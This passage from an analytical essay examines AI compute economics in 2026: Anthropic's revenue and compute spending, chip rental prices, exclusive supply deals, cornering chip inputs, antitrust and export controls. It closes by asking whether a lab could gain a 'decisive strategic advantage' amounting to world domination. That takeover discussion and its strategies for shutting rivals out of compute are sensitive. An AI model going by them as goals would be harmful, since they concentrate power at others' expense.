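With η at 1.5, this is about 4 instead of 8 for a leader that starts with 11% of the world's chips. By then the leader would have about 20% of them. The example favors the leader, though, because in it every chip in the world can change hands at once.

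### Anthropic's bidding power in 2026

Anthropic is the closest thing to a test, because it published its accounts before its initial public offering (IPO) in November. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.58 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The table shows later results, using figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), with some entries worked out by subtraction. Interim accounts like these are normally unaudited.

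| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | $1.70 |

In the first quarter of 2025 the last figure was $0.40. Better algorithms may not be the main cause of this fivefold rise in a little over a year, although it resembles the mechanism in the auction. Anthropic had bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that the company credits the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of that capacity.

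Anthropic could have paid more for chips. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and received $16.3 billion from them. Tom's Hardware estimates that it kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At that margin, the chips that served customers could have cost more than five times as much before revenue no longer covered these expenses.

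Anthropic's revenue rose by about $3.10 for every dollar it added to its compute bill between the first and second quarters, but by less than $1.30 between the second and third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of the third-quarter bill went on short-term compute, which Anthropic said "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals. Some of that compute also went into research, which may earn money later. Anthropic's annualised revenue still reached $81 billion by the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to the company's own unaudited extrapolation (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026).

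### Renting a rival's data center

In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Epoch AI put the price at up to $15 billion a year and thought it might include a large premium. If $15 billion covered Colossus 1 alone, each H100-equivalent would cost about $5.70 an hour, roughly double the $2.74 that H100s rented for in mid-October transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The true price is lower by an unknown amount because the deal also includes part of Colossus 2.

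The deal has since grown from $1.25 billion a month to two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). That would be $37 billion a year, close to Anthropic's total rate of compute spending in the third quarter. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* puts the total at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. These are contract ceilings, and Anthropic hasn't yet paid most of the money.

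This is the clearest case so far of chips moving from one developer to another that could pay more for them. But SpaceX can take the chips back, because either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. They can give notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March, so Anthropic could lose the first batch by early April.

The rent also helps to pay for a rival's next chips. A year's rent at the full rate would roughly cover the $38 billion cost of building a one-gigawatt data center. In October Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company had secured $40 billion of debt to buy more chips. A follower that owns its chips gets paid for giving them up, unlike the follower in the auction example, which lost 17 chips and got nothing for them.

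### OpenAI's budget and the price of a chip-hour

OpenAI has a bigger budget than Anthropic. It plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, a figure Epoch AI repeated in September, but it has published no accounts to check this against. Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion in the first nine months of the year. If it spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total would be about $29 billion, or 57% of OpenAI's plan.

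Part of OpenAI's advantage comes from committing money earlier. According to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had underestimated how much compute it would need. Amodei had said in February that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others, and the company then had to make up the difference with expensive short-term rentals. A developer that orders chips a year early with investors' money can have more of them than one that earns more per chip today.

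Rental prices had risen about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI. By late October, rent was up 35% on the year for the H100, 160% for the newer H200 and 120% for the B200, a Blackwell chip, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Those figures came from the price tracker Ornn Data via Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January, though old chips normally get cheaper. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

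These numbers are less reliable than they look. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian account of the same Ornn data, reports that rents fell in the first quarter, leaving H100s and B200s about 23% below their January level, and recovered in the spring. That is hard to reconcile with a 30% rise by May. In mid-October, the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 in actual transactions. These are also all short-term prices, while the largest developers get most of their chips under long contracts. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely causes of the increase, which is consistent with the auction, but demand for open models has grown too.

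### The loop from revenue to chips

A leader that spends its revenue on chips might keep widening its lead. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips make the AI more capable. They consider the effect on single companies already obvious. The same equations can describe one company's sales or a whole economy's output.

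Their condition for progress that keeps accelerating adds the loop to the one in which AI improves its own algorithms. Leaving out data, and counting capability in units of effective training compute, it becomes

$$c + y + r\,\alpha\,y > 1$$

Here c is the strength of the research loop, which an earlier section wrote as r × ε × 6.5. y is the percentage rise in revenue from 1% more effective training compute, r is the returns to research effort, and α is the weight of compute in that effort. The y on its own covers revenue that the developer spends on training, and the last term covers revenue that it spends on experiments and on running AI researchers.

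At the earlier estimate of a 9% gain per point, c is about 0.6. Nobody has measured y. If y were 0.3, with r at 1 and α at 0.5, the sum would be 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 1.05, and the developer would pass the threshold just by reinvesting what it earned.

The condition assumes that 1% more revenue buys 1% more chips, which requires that one company's purchases don't raise the price much. In the auction example, the leader's spending rose by 75% but its chips by only a third, so each extra 1% of spending bought about 0.5% more chips. At that rate, the two revenue terms are halved and the sum falls to about 0.8, below the threshold. The loop is therefore strongest for a small developer in a growing market, and it weakens as a leader becomes large enough to raise chip prices.

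The loop is also slow. If a leader has to order capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and its efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, that efficiency could double three or four times before today's revenue became working chips.

A leader's revenue also depends on how much its AI improves at work customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI could get much better at algorithms, where a computer can easily check the results, while improving slowly at most other work. The leader's M would then grow quickly in research but slowly in its products. A rival might still earn as much per chip from customers as the leader does. To outbid that rival, the leader would need investors to value its research more than the rival's sales.

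### Long contracts and rivals' own chips

In the auction, either developer could bid for any of the 100 chips, but in reality most existing chips are under contract or belong to companies that use them. Anthropic's commitments total about $895.4 billion, with more than $450 billion due by 2030 and the rest by 2045. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus, in which Anthropic had to pay about 80% of at least $518 billion whether or not it used the capacity. Such contracts, which rivals also have, keep chips from higher bidders for years.

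A leader can still compete for new chips. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, about 62% of the chips running at the end of the year are new. A leader that started with 11% of the stock would end the year with about 17% if it won a fifth of the new chips, or 35% if it won half. No developer has come close to buying half of a year's output, and other customers have already ordered much of it.

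Google doesn't have to outbid rivals for the chips it designs. Broadcom, which helps make them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI. That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, though some of the chips were for Anthropic. Higher rental prices still affect Google, because it gives up more revenue on each chip it keeps for DeepMind. It may accept that loss to keep its own lab competitive, and its large advertising profits would let it do so for a long time.

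Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic and also compete with it. Anthropic is leasing its own chips and data centers to depend on them less, but some of that capacity may never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements that include a right to terminate or depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due by the end of September 2027.

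Suppliers may also prefer to ration chips instead of selling them to the highest bidder. A chip maker that sold everything to one developer would depend on that customer and might have to accept lower prices later. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more than its compute could serve, even though it could have paid far more for the chips it used. This shortage would be odd if every supplier sold to the highest bidder, but it doesn't prove rationing, because a company that signed its contracts a year earlier can also run short when demand jumps.

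### Money and the risk of bidding too much

Money is probably not the tightest limit for a leader that investors believe in. Anthropic's November IPO raised $107.3 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale of shares to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). All three supply Anthropic's compute, directly or indirectly, so part of the money will return to them. The IPO fits Epoch AI's judgment in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate constraint. Anthropic raised the money even though investors were nervous. The Nasdaq stock index had fallen more than 11% since early October, and shares in heavily indebted cloud companies had fallen sharply.

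A leader that outbids its rivals risks committing to chips it can't pay for. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once its suppliers delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If a leader's advantage were temporary, it would still owe money for its chips long after the advantage ended.

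### What slow supply does to price and to rivals

More money can't quickly produce more chips. Manufacturers have to make processors and high-bandwidth memory and package them together, and the finished chips need a data center with a power connection. A shortage at any of these steps holds up the rest, and new factories and power lines take years to build. In *AI's compute wars* (April 2026), Axios put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and judged that this wouldn't buy enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic warns its investors about shortages of chips and equipment and delays in getting power. In June, American energy regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting data centers and other large users.

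In the auction example, supply is fixed at 100 chips, the price rises 31%, and the follower falls from 50 chips to 33. If factories could make any number of chips at the old price, the leader would double its chips to 100 and the follower would keep its 50. The leader has two-thirds of the chips in both cases, so slow supply doesn't give it a larger share in this example. Slow supply does mean that the leader's extra chips come from the follower and that both pay a higher price.

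Real supply is between these extremes. Because the world's stock of compute is growing 2.6-fold a year, a follower whose share dropped from 50% to 33% within a year would still end the year with about 1.7 times as much compute as it started with. Its research would speed up even as it lost ground to the leader. Companies that rent by the hour and have neither old contracts nor chips of their own are worst placed, because they pay the higher price on everything they use. Many smaller developers fit that description better than Google, Meta or OpenAI do.

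### Secrecy costs the leader revenue

A leader that keeps its best model to itself protects M but earns no money from that model to bid for chips. This secrecy has become more expensive. In 2025 Anthropic's sales were less than its compute bill. In the first half of 2026, customers used at most 27% of its compute but paid almost twice the whole bill. Serving nobody would have raised its research compute by a factor of at most about 1.4, and Anthropic would have had to pay the whole bill with money from elsewhere.

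The leader could keep selling an older model, but customers would compare it with whatever rivals are selling. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million over the same period. If a modest change in relative quality can slow growth this much within one quarter, a leader that held back its best models for a year could lose much of its income.

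Investors can replace that income for a while, because they pay for what they expect a company to earn. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and the company still sold its shares above the planned price range. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, and the share sale raised roughly another $105 billion for the company. Together these sums would cover a little over half of the commitments due by 2030, even with no revenue. But those investors were buying shares in a company whose sales had grown more than tenfold in a year. They would have to take a secret model's abilities largely on trust, unless an outside evaluator vouched for them, as METR did in November for the research speed-up from Anthropic's unreleased model.

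How much lost revenue matters depends on how quickly the leader's algorithms improve. At 3x a year, the leader would need about 15 months of complete secrecy to reach even the lower break-even M of 4, long enough for lost sales to reduce how many chips it could buy. If automated research improved algorithms 1,000-fold in a year, it would need only about two and a half months. Anthropic could easily pay its bills from cash for that long. But chips ordered during that time would arrive a year or more later, so it would have to compete with roughly the share of compute it had at the start.

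## Exclusive supply deals and attempts to corner the chip market

A leader that can't get more chips in time could try to limit how many its rivals get. By the identity in the first section, halving a follower's chips helps the leader as much as doubling its own.

### Buying a lot and shutting others out

Most big supply deals exist to get chips made that otherwise wouldn't be. A buyer that prepays helps the supplier build a factory or data center and gets some of the output in return. Some suppliers win large orders by offering warrants, which are rights to buy the supplier's shares later at a set price. Others invest in the customer. These deals hurt rivals only when the supplier can't make enough for everyone.

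Other contract terms affect rivals directly. An exclusive contract can stop a supplier from serving the buyer's competitors. A right of first refusal lets a company match any offer before its partner deals with someone else. A buyer can also take so much of an input that other chip designers can't finish their products. The most likely targets are high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. A buyer has cornered the market if it gets enough of an input that everyone else has to accept its price.

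### OpenAI and the memory makers

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement with Samsung and SK hynix looked like an attempt to corner the memory market. These two companies and Micron make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. OpenAI (2025) said that the two companies were "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month" as part of Stargate, its data-center program. TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* cited an estimate that this volume could be up to 40% of the world's DRAM production.

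But the companies had signed only preliminary agreements. SK Group (2025) described its own as a letter of intent, with volumes to be settled in later talks, and noted that 900,000 wafers a month was more than double the whole industry's HBM capacity. OpenAI gives that figure for both suppliers combined, while SK Group gives it for SK hynix alone. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) describes the number as a production target, not a binding order.

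A year later OpenAI was still looking for memory. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Samsung and SK hynix in Korea at the end of October 2026, but neither company announced a new supply deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. Samsung had already sold all of its 2027 HBM. SK hynix said its output through 2029 was effectively accounted for, including volumes still under negotiation, and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. Altman probably wouldn't have needed the trip if the 2025 letters had reserved two-fifths of the world's memory for OpenAI.

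OpenAI seems to have secured some memory. In March, Business Day's *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI’s first in-house AI processor* (2026) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that Samsung would supply up to 800 million gigabits of the newest HBM in the second half of the year. That would be enough for about 350,000 chips with as much memory as Nvidia's Rubin. The day before the report, Samsung had signed a memorandum to become a key HBM supplier to the chip designer AMD.

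### AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom

OpenAI's deal with AMD covers up to 6 gigawatts of chips, but AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that OpenAI committed only to the first gigawatt. In return, OpenAI got a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The shares vest in blocks as OpenAI buys more chips, and the last block also requires an AMD share price of $600. At that price, the whole warrant would be worth $96 billion. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep buying from AMD, but the filing describes no limit on AMD's sales to anyone else.

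The agreement with Nvidia contains an exclusive term, but it shuts out other chip makers rather than other AI developers. OpenAI will lease a data center campus in Ohio for 20 years from SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*, reports that the first 4.25 gigawatts will run on Nvidia's systems, "subject to limited exceptions". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia got this exclusivity in return for its financial support.

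That support is a guarantee of up to $105 billion. If OpenAI defaulted, and a new tenant or a sale didn't bring in enough, Nvidia would cover the shortfall. Nvidia first considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, and its shares fell 5% in late July after the press reported the talks. The guarantee takes effect building by building, starting in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, and Nvidia has paid nothing under it so far, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). OpenAI can't use any of this capacity before 2028.

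NVIDIA said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" were about 12 gigawatts, but did not say how much of that was only planned. It also said it would provide credit support to another leading AI developer for nearly 2 gigawatts, and had invested nearly $50 billion in such developers. A supplier with stakes in several rivals has little reason to help one of them keep chips from the others.

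OpenAI is also designing its own chips with Broadcom. It unveiled the first, Jalapeno, which is meant for running finished models, in June 2026, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI та Samsung спільно розроблятимуть нове покоління ШІ-чипів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. In July, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 26 gigawatts of contracted capacity for OpenAI: 10 from Nvidia, 6 from AMD and 10 from Broadcom. That is almost 14 times what OpenAI had running at the end of 2025. The count includes all 6 of AMD's gigawatts, though OpenAI had to buy only one, and Air Street Press warns that most of the total is "still a contract rather than a cluster".

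### Anthropic's clouds and the end of Microsoft's exclusivity

In April 2026 Anthropic signed new multi-gigawatt agreements with Amazon and Google, its two main suppliers and also its investors. Amazon aimed to have 1 gigawatt of its Trainium chips running for Anthropic within the year. Neither company supplies only Anthropic. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, according to Epoch AI.

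Microsoft had the industry's best-known exclusive deal, with OpenAI. When it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it became the company's only cloud provider. In January 2025 the companies replaced this arrangement with a right of first refusal for Microsoft on new capacity. Microsoft gave that up too in October 2025, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The exclusivity had required OpenAI to get its compute from Microsoft but left Microsoft free to serve other customers. In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

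| Deal | Announced size | Position by late 2026 | Whom the terms shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with Samsung and SK hynix | 900,000 wafers a month | Letters of intent, volumes left open | Nobody |
| OpenAI with AMD | 6 gigawatts | First gigawatt binding | Nobody |
| OpenAI with Nvidia in Ohio | 4.25 gigawatts | Leases signed, opening from 2028 | Other chip makers, at that site |
| OpenAI with Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | First chip unveiled in June | Nobody known |
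| Anthropic with Amazon and Google | Several gigawatts each | Capacity arriving over several years | Nobody, since both also supply OpenAI |
| Microsoft with OpenAI | All of OpenAI's cloud computing | Exclusivity over | Other clouds, while it lasted |

### Nvidia's hold on memory and packaging

Nvidia comes closer to cornering an input than any AI developer does. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Both increases were mostly for memory. Of the $390 billion, $203 billion falls in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. Nvidia has suggested that it could prepay suppliers so they expand faster.

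Nvidia is also reserving packaging capacity. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports agreements worth almost $3 billion with the chip packager Amkor, and that Kinsus, which makes the small boards that chips sit on, will increase the capacity it sets aside for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. In July, NVIDIA (2026) announced letters of intent with SK Group that included a long-term memory partnership, so SK hynix has signed such letters with both Nvidia and OpenAI.

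These purchases hurt companies that design competing chips, including AMD, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. They do much less to deny compute to AI developers, because Nvidia puts the memory into chips that it sells to nearly all of them. Google is the most exposed developer because it relies mainly on its own chips. The shortage also costs Nvidia money, because the company has kept to the prices in its old orders while memory gets more expensive. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% next quarter.

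### What a corner in chips would cost

The previous section's auction gives a rough idea of what it would cost to take chips from a rival. Suppose again that there are 100 chips, η is 1.5, a chip costs 1 today, and two developers with equally good algorithms have 50 chips each. This time the leader wants to take chips from the follower whether or not it can use them, so it has to pay at least what the follower would pay.

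| Chips left to the follower | Leader's chips | Price per chip | Leader's total bill | Value of the last chip to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 75 | 1.6 | 119 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 90 | 2.9 | 263 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 95 | 4.6 | 441 | 0.65 |

To leave the follower with 10 chips, the leader pays over five times its original bill for 1.8 times as many chips, and the last chip costs more than four times what it is worth in the leader's own work. If the stock grows at the world's recent 2.6-fold annual rate, there will be 260 chips after a year, and the leader will have to hold 250 of them to keep the follower at 10. At the same raised price, its bill would be about 15 times the original. That price would also encourage manufacturers to expand.

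Nvidia's data-center sales were $107.6 billion in its latest quarter. Buying a full year's output at that rate would cost about $430 billion, more than eight times OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, and rivals could still use Google's or Amazon's chips. The leader would also need buildings and electricity to run the chips. At the usual 30% annual gain in cost-effectiveness, an idle chip loses about a quarter of its value in a year. Chip rents rose in 2026 instead, so hoarding might have been profitable this year, but the owner would have to rent the chips out to collect that profit, which would put them back on the market.

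Nvidia would have to agree to any exclusive deal. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, put OpenAI's spending on its chips at about $600 billion through 2030, according to CNA's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. That is roughly $135 billion a year, about a third of what Nvidia's data-center business now earns. An exclusive customer would have to make up the other two-thirds, and afterwards Nvidia would have no other buyers. In August, Nvidia called itself a "neutral partner" to governments and smaller cloud companies.

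### Silver, 1979 to 1980

Nelson Bunker Hunt and his brother William Herbert, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, tried something similar with silver. They bought bars and futures contracts, which are promises to buy at a set price on a set date, and took delivery of the metal instead of closing the contracts for cash. By most estimates they gathered about 100 million ounces, perhaps a third of the silver outside government hands. The price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to $49.45 on 18 January 1980.

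If the brothers had bought all 100 million ounces at the early price of $6.08, they would have paid $608 million for silver worth $4.9 billion at the peak. But selling that much would have crashed the price, and as long as they held on, other people kept selling. Households melted down coins and cutlery, and industrial users cut back. The COMEX futures exchange in New York restricted buying with borrowed money on 7 January, and two weeks later allowed traders only to close existing positions. By 27 March the price had fallen to $10.80.

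Even then, 100 million ounces bought at $6.08 would have shown a profit of $472 million. But in January, near the peak, the brothers had agreed to buy 19 million ounces from Engelhard, a metals company, at $35 an ounce, with payment due on 31 March. They owed $665 million for silver now worth $205 million. That $460 million loss was nearly as large as the profit they would have made on the 100 million ounces. They also had losses on futures, which exchanges collect in cash every day. When they couldn't pay, a group of banks lent them $1.1 billion so that their brokers wouldn't fail too. In 1988 a jury ordered them to pay more than $130 million to Minpeco, a Peruvian state company that had lost money when the price jumped.

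Cornering AI chips would be easier than cornering silver in one respect, because extra supply would arrive more slowly. Households have no AI chips to sell, and new factories take years to build. But stored chips become obsolete, unlike silver. The Hunts also faced an exchange that could change its rules against them, and a chip buyer would face suppliers and governments that can do much the same.

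### When exclusion pays

A leader can profit from a chip shortage without cornering the whole market. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can gain when an input becomes more expensive if its rivals' costs rise by more than its own. In the simplest version of their condition, the price of the final product has to rise by more than the company's own cost per unit.

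Suppose the leader needs $4 worth of chips to serve a customer and the follower, whose algorithms are half as efficient, needs $8. If chips become 50% more expensive, the leader's cost rises by $2 and the follower's by $4. If the follower can raise its price by $4 to cover this, and the leader matches the increase, the leader earns $2 more per customer. The higher price would drive away some customers, but the leader's total profit could still rise. So a leader with a high M might welcome more expensive chips and bid more for them than their use is worth to it, which an ordinary buyer wouldn't do.

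Critics of this theory, mostly from the Chicago school of economics, reply that suppliers demand payment for giving up a customer. Suppose a developer with no competitor would earn $100 billion, and two competitors would earn $35 billion each. Shutting out the follower is then worth $65 billion to the leader, while the follower would pay a supplier up to $35 billion to stay in business. The leader can outbid the follower if there is only one supplier. With two suppliers, either of which could serve the follower, the leader has to pay each of them more than $35 billion, and the total of over $70 billion is more than exclusion is worth.

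How much an exclusive deal hurts rivals depends mainly on how many other suppliers they have. A developer can get chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon, but TSMC of Taiwan manufactures all the leading designs, and every advanced factory gets its best lithography machines, which print the circuits, from ASML of the Netherlands. An exclusive contract with TSMC would therefore do far more damage than one with any chip designer. It would also cost far more, since TSMC would lose nearly all of its biggest customers.

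Suppliers can sell exclusivity too cheaply if they don't coordinate. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) studies a seller who signs up buyers so that a new competitor can't reach a workable size. The same logic applies to a buyer signing up suppliers. Suppose a follower needs at least 30 chips to train a competitive model, and three suppliers have 20 each. If two sign with the leader, the third can't supply enough chips alone and might as well sign for a small payment. Each supplier that expects the others to sign will accept little, so the leader could get all three for much less than $35 billion each. The follower's best defence is to sign long-term contracts first, which the largest developers have already done.

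A developer that expects automated research to give it decisive power within months would value that power more than any of these profits, and a partial squeeze on chip supply at the right moment might be enough to secure it. But rivals who believe the same thing would also pay much more to keep competing, and so might their governments.

### Competition law

American law allows a company to buy as much as it wants for its own use, but a contract that shuts out competitors can violate the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute. Courts look at how much of the market the contract closes off. In its 2001 Microsoft decision, a federal appeals court put the usual threshold for a violation at roughly 40% to 50%. A contract that tied up only one developer's 11% or 17% of the world's compute would fall well short of that.

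Overpaying to keep supplies from a rival is harder to prove. In 2007 the US Supreme Court threw out a $79 million award to Ross-Simmons, a sawmill that blamed its closure on the timber company Weyerhaeuser for bidding up the price of logs. The court ruled that a plaintiff has to show that the high bids made the buyer sell its own products below cost, and that the buyer had a dangerous probability of recovering its losses later. A plaintiff suing an AI developer that loses money might easily show the first, but showing the second would require predicting who will win the AI race.

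The US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, its staff warned that the deals could affect other developers' access to compute and make it harder to switch clouds, but didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Britain's competition authority examined the same three relationships in 2024 and 2025 and concluded that none qualified for a merger investigation, in the Microsoft case because Microsoft influenced OpenAI without controlling it. Merger law mainly concerns who controls a company, so a supply contract combined with a minority stake often falls outside it.

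Companies also draft their deals with these laws in mind. AMD's warrant to OpenAI requires both companies to seek antitrust approval if OpenAI needs it to exercise its rights, but neither has to sell a business or give up a contract to get it. Air Street Press calls Nvidia's arrangement with the chip designer Groq an acquisition, while Nvidia calls it a partnership. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. That is an ordinary takeover that regulators can review.

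China has taken the strongest action against Nvidia. In September 2025 its market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Those conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, but American export rules forbid some of that supply.

Antitrust enforcement is slow. The Justice Department sued Microsoft in May 1998, and the appeals court did not rule until June 2001. At the 1,000-fold annual improvement considered earlier, a leader would need to keep chips from its rivals for only a few months to pull far ahead.

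### Exclusion by governments

Governments can use the law to cut off a rival's chip supply, which would be illegal or ruinously expensive for a company. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China without a license. It tightened the restrictions a year later and extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and it joined Japan in restricting some older ones. Chinese factories therefore make their best chips with less suitable equipment, and Huawei is short of memory.

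US export restrictions have sharply reduced Nvidia's direct sales to China. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted destinations had been bringing in 20% to 25% of its data-center revenue. Washington has since allowed some sales of the H200, an older chip, but in the quarter to July 2026 these made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is fewer than 30,000 chips. Nvidia's forecasts include no revenue from data-center chips in China.

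Export controls don't explain all of the fall, because Beijing has also pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Chinese buyers also stocked up before several of the rules took effect. Even if China has somewhat more than the measured 10% of the world's compute, that is a small share for a country with DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other serious AI developers.

While chips are scarce, other buyers take the ones China can't buy. A fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue in its latest quarter would be about $21 billion, more than twice what Anthropic spent on compute in its third quarter. Export controls have therefore probably given American developers more chips, as well as leaving Chinese developers with fewer. But they help OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI alike, so they don't widen a leader's gap with its closest rivals.

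Export policy can also change faster than factories do. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries, and the Trump administration scrapped it that May. A leader that relied on export controls to hold rivals back would depend on government decisions.

A government could go further and favor one company. The Defense Production Act, a US law from the Korean War, lets the president require suppliers to fill certain orders first when national defense calls for it. Such an order could put one developer ahead of Nvidia's other customers without it having to outbid them. The developer would then owe its position to the government, which could presumably ask for something in return.

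## Whether decisive power requires most of the world's compute

A leader wouldn't need most of the world's chips if it could dominate everyone else with the ones it already had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of this power in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the same definition.

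The definition doesn't mention compute. It describes what the holder could do, so a leader might have the advantage but be too cautious or too ethical to use it. Whether a leader has the advantage also depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the holder may have to be safe from every later attack.

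### The argument from numbers

If AI does most of the work, the chips that run it determine how much work each side can do. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, expects inference compute to become a main determinant of economic power, much as labor is today. If everyone's algorithms were equally good, a leader with 11% of the world's compute could run one AI worker for every eight run elsewhere. The rest of the world could use its AI workers to defend networks, design weapons and work out how the leader's inventions function.

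In some kinds of fighting, being outnumbered is worse than the ratio suggests. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modeled a battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. If a side has N units of quality q, its fighting strength is

$$qN^2$$

A force outnumbered eight to one would need units 64 times as good to match its opponents. If the opponents were eight separate forces of equal size, fought one at a time, units eight times as good would be enough. In this model, the leader's rivals therefore multiply the quality it needs by eight when they form a coalition. The model suits drones better than research or hacking, where one discovery can be worth more than any number of ordinary workers.

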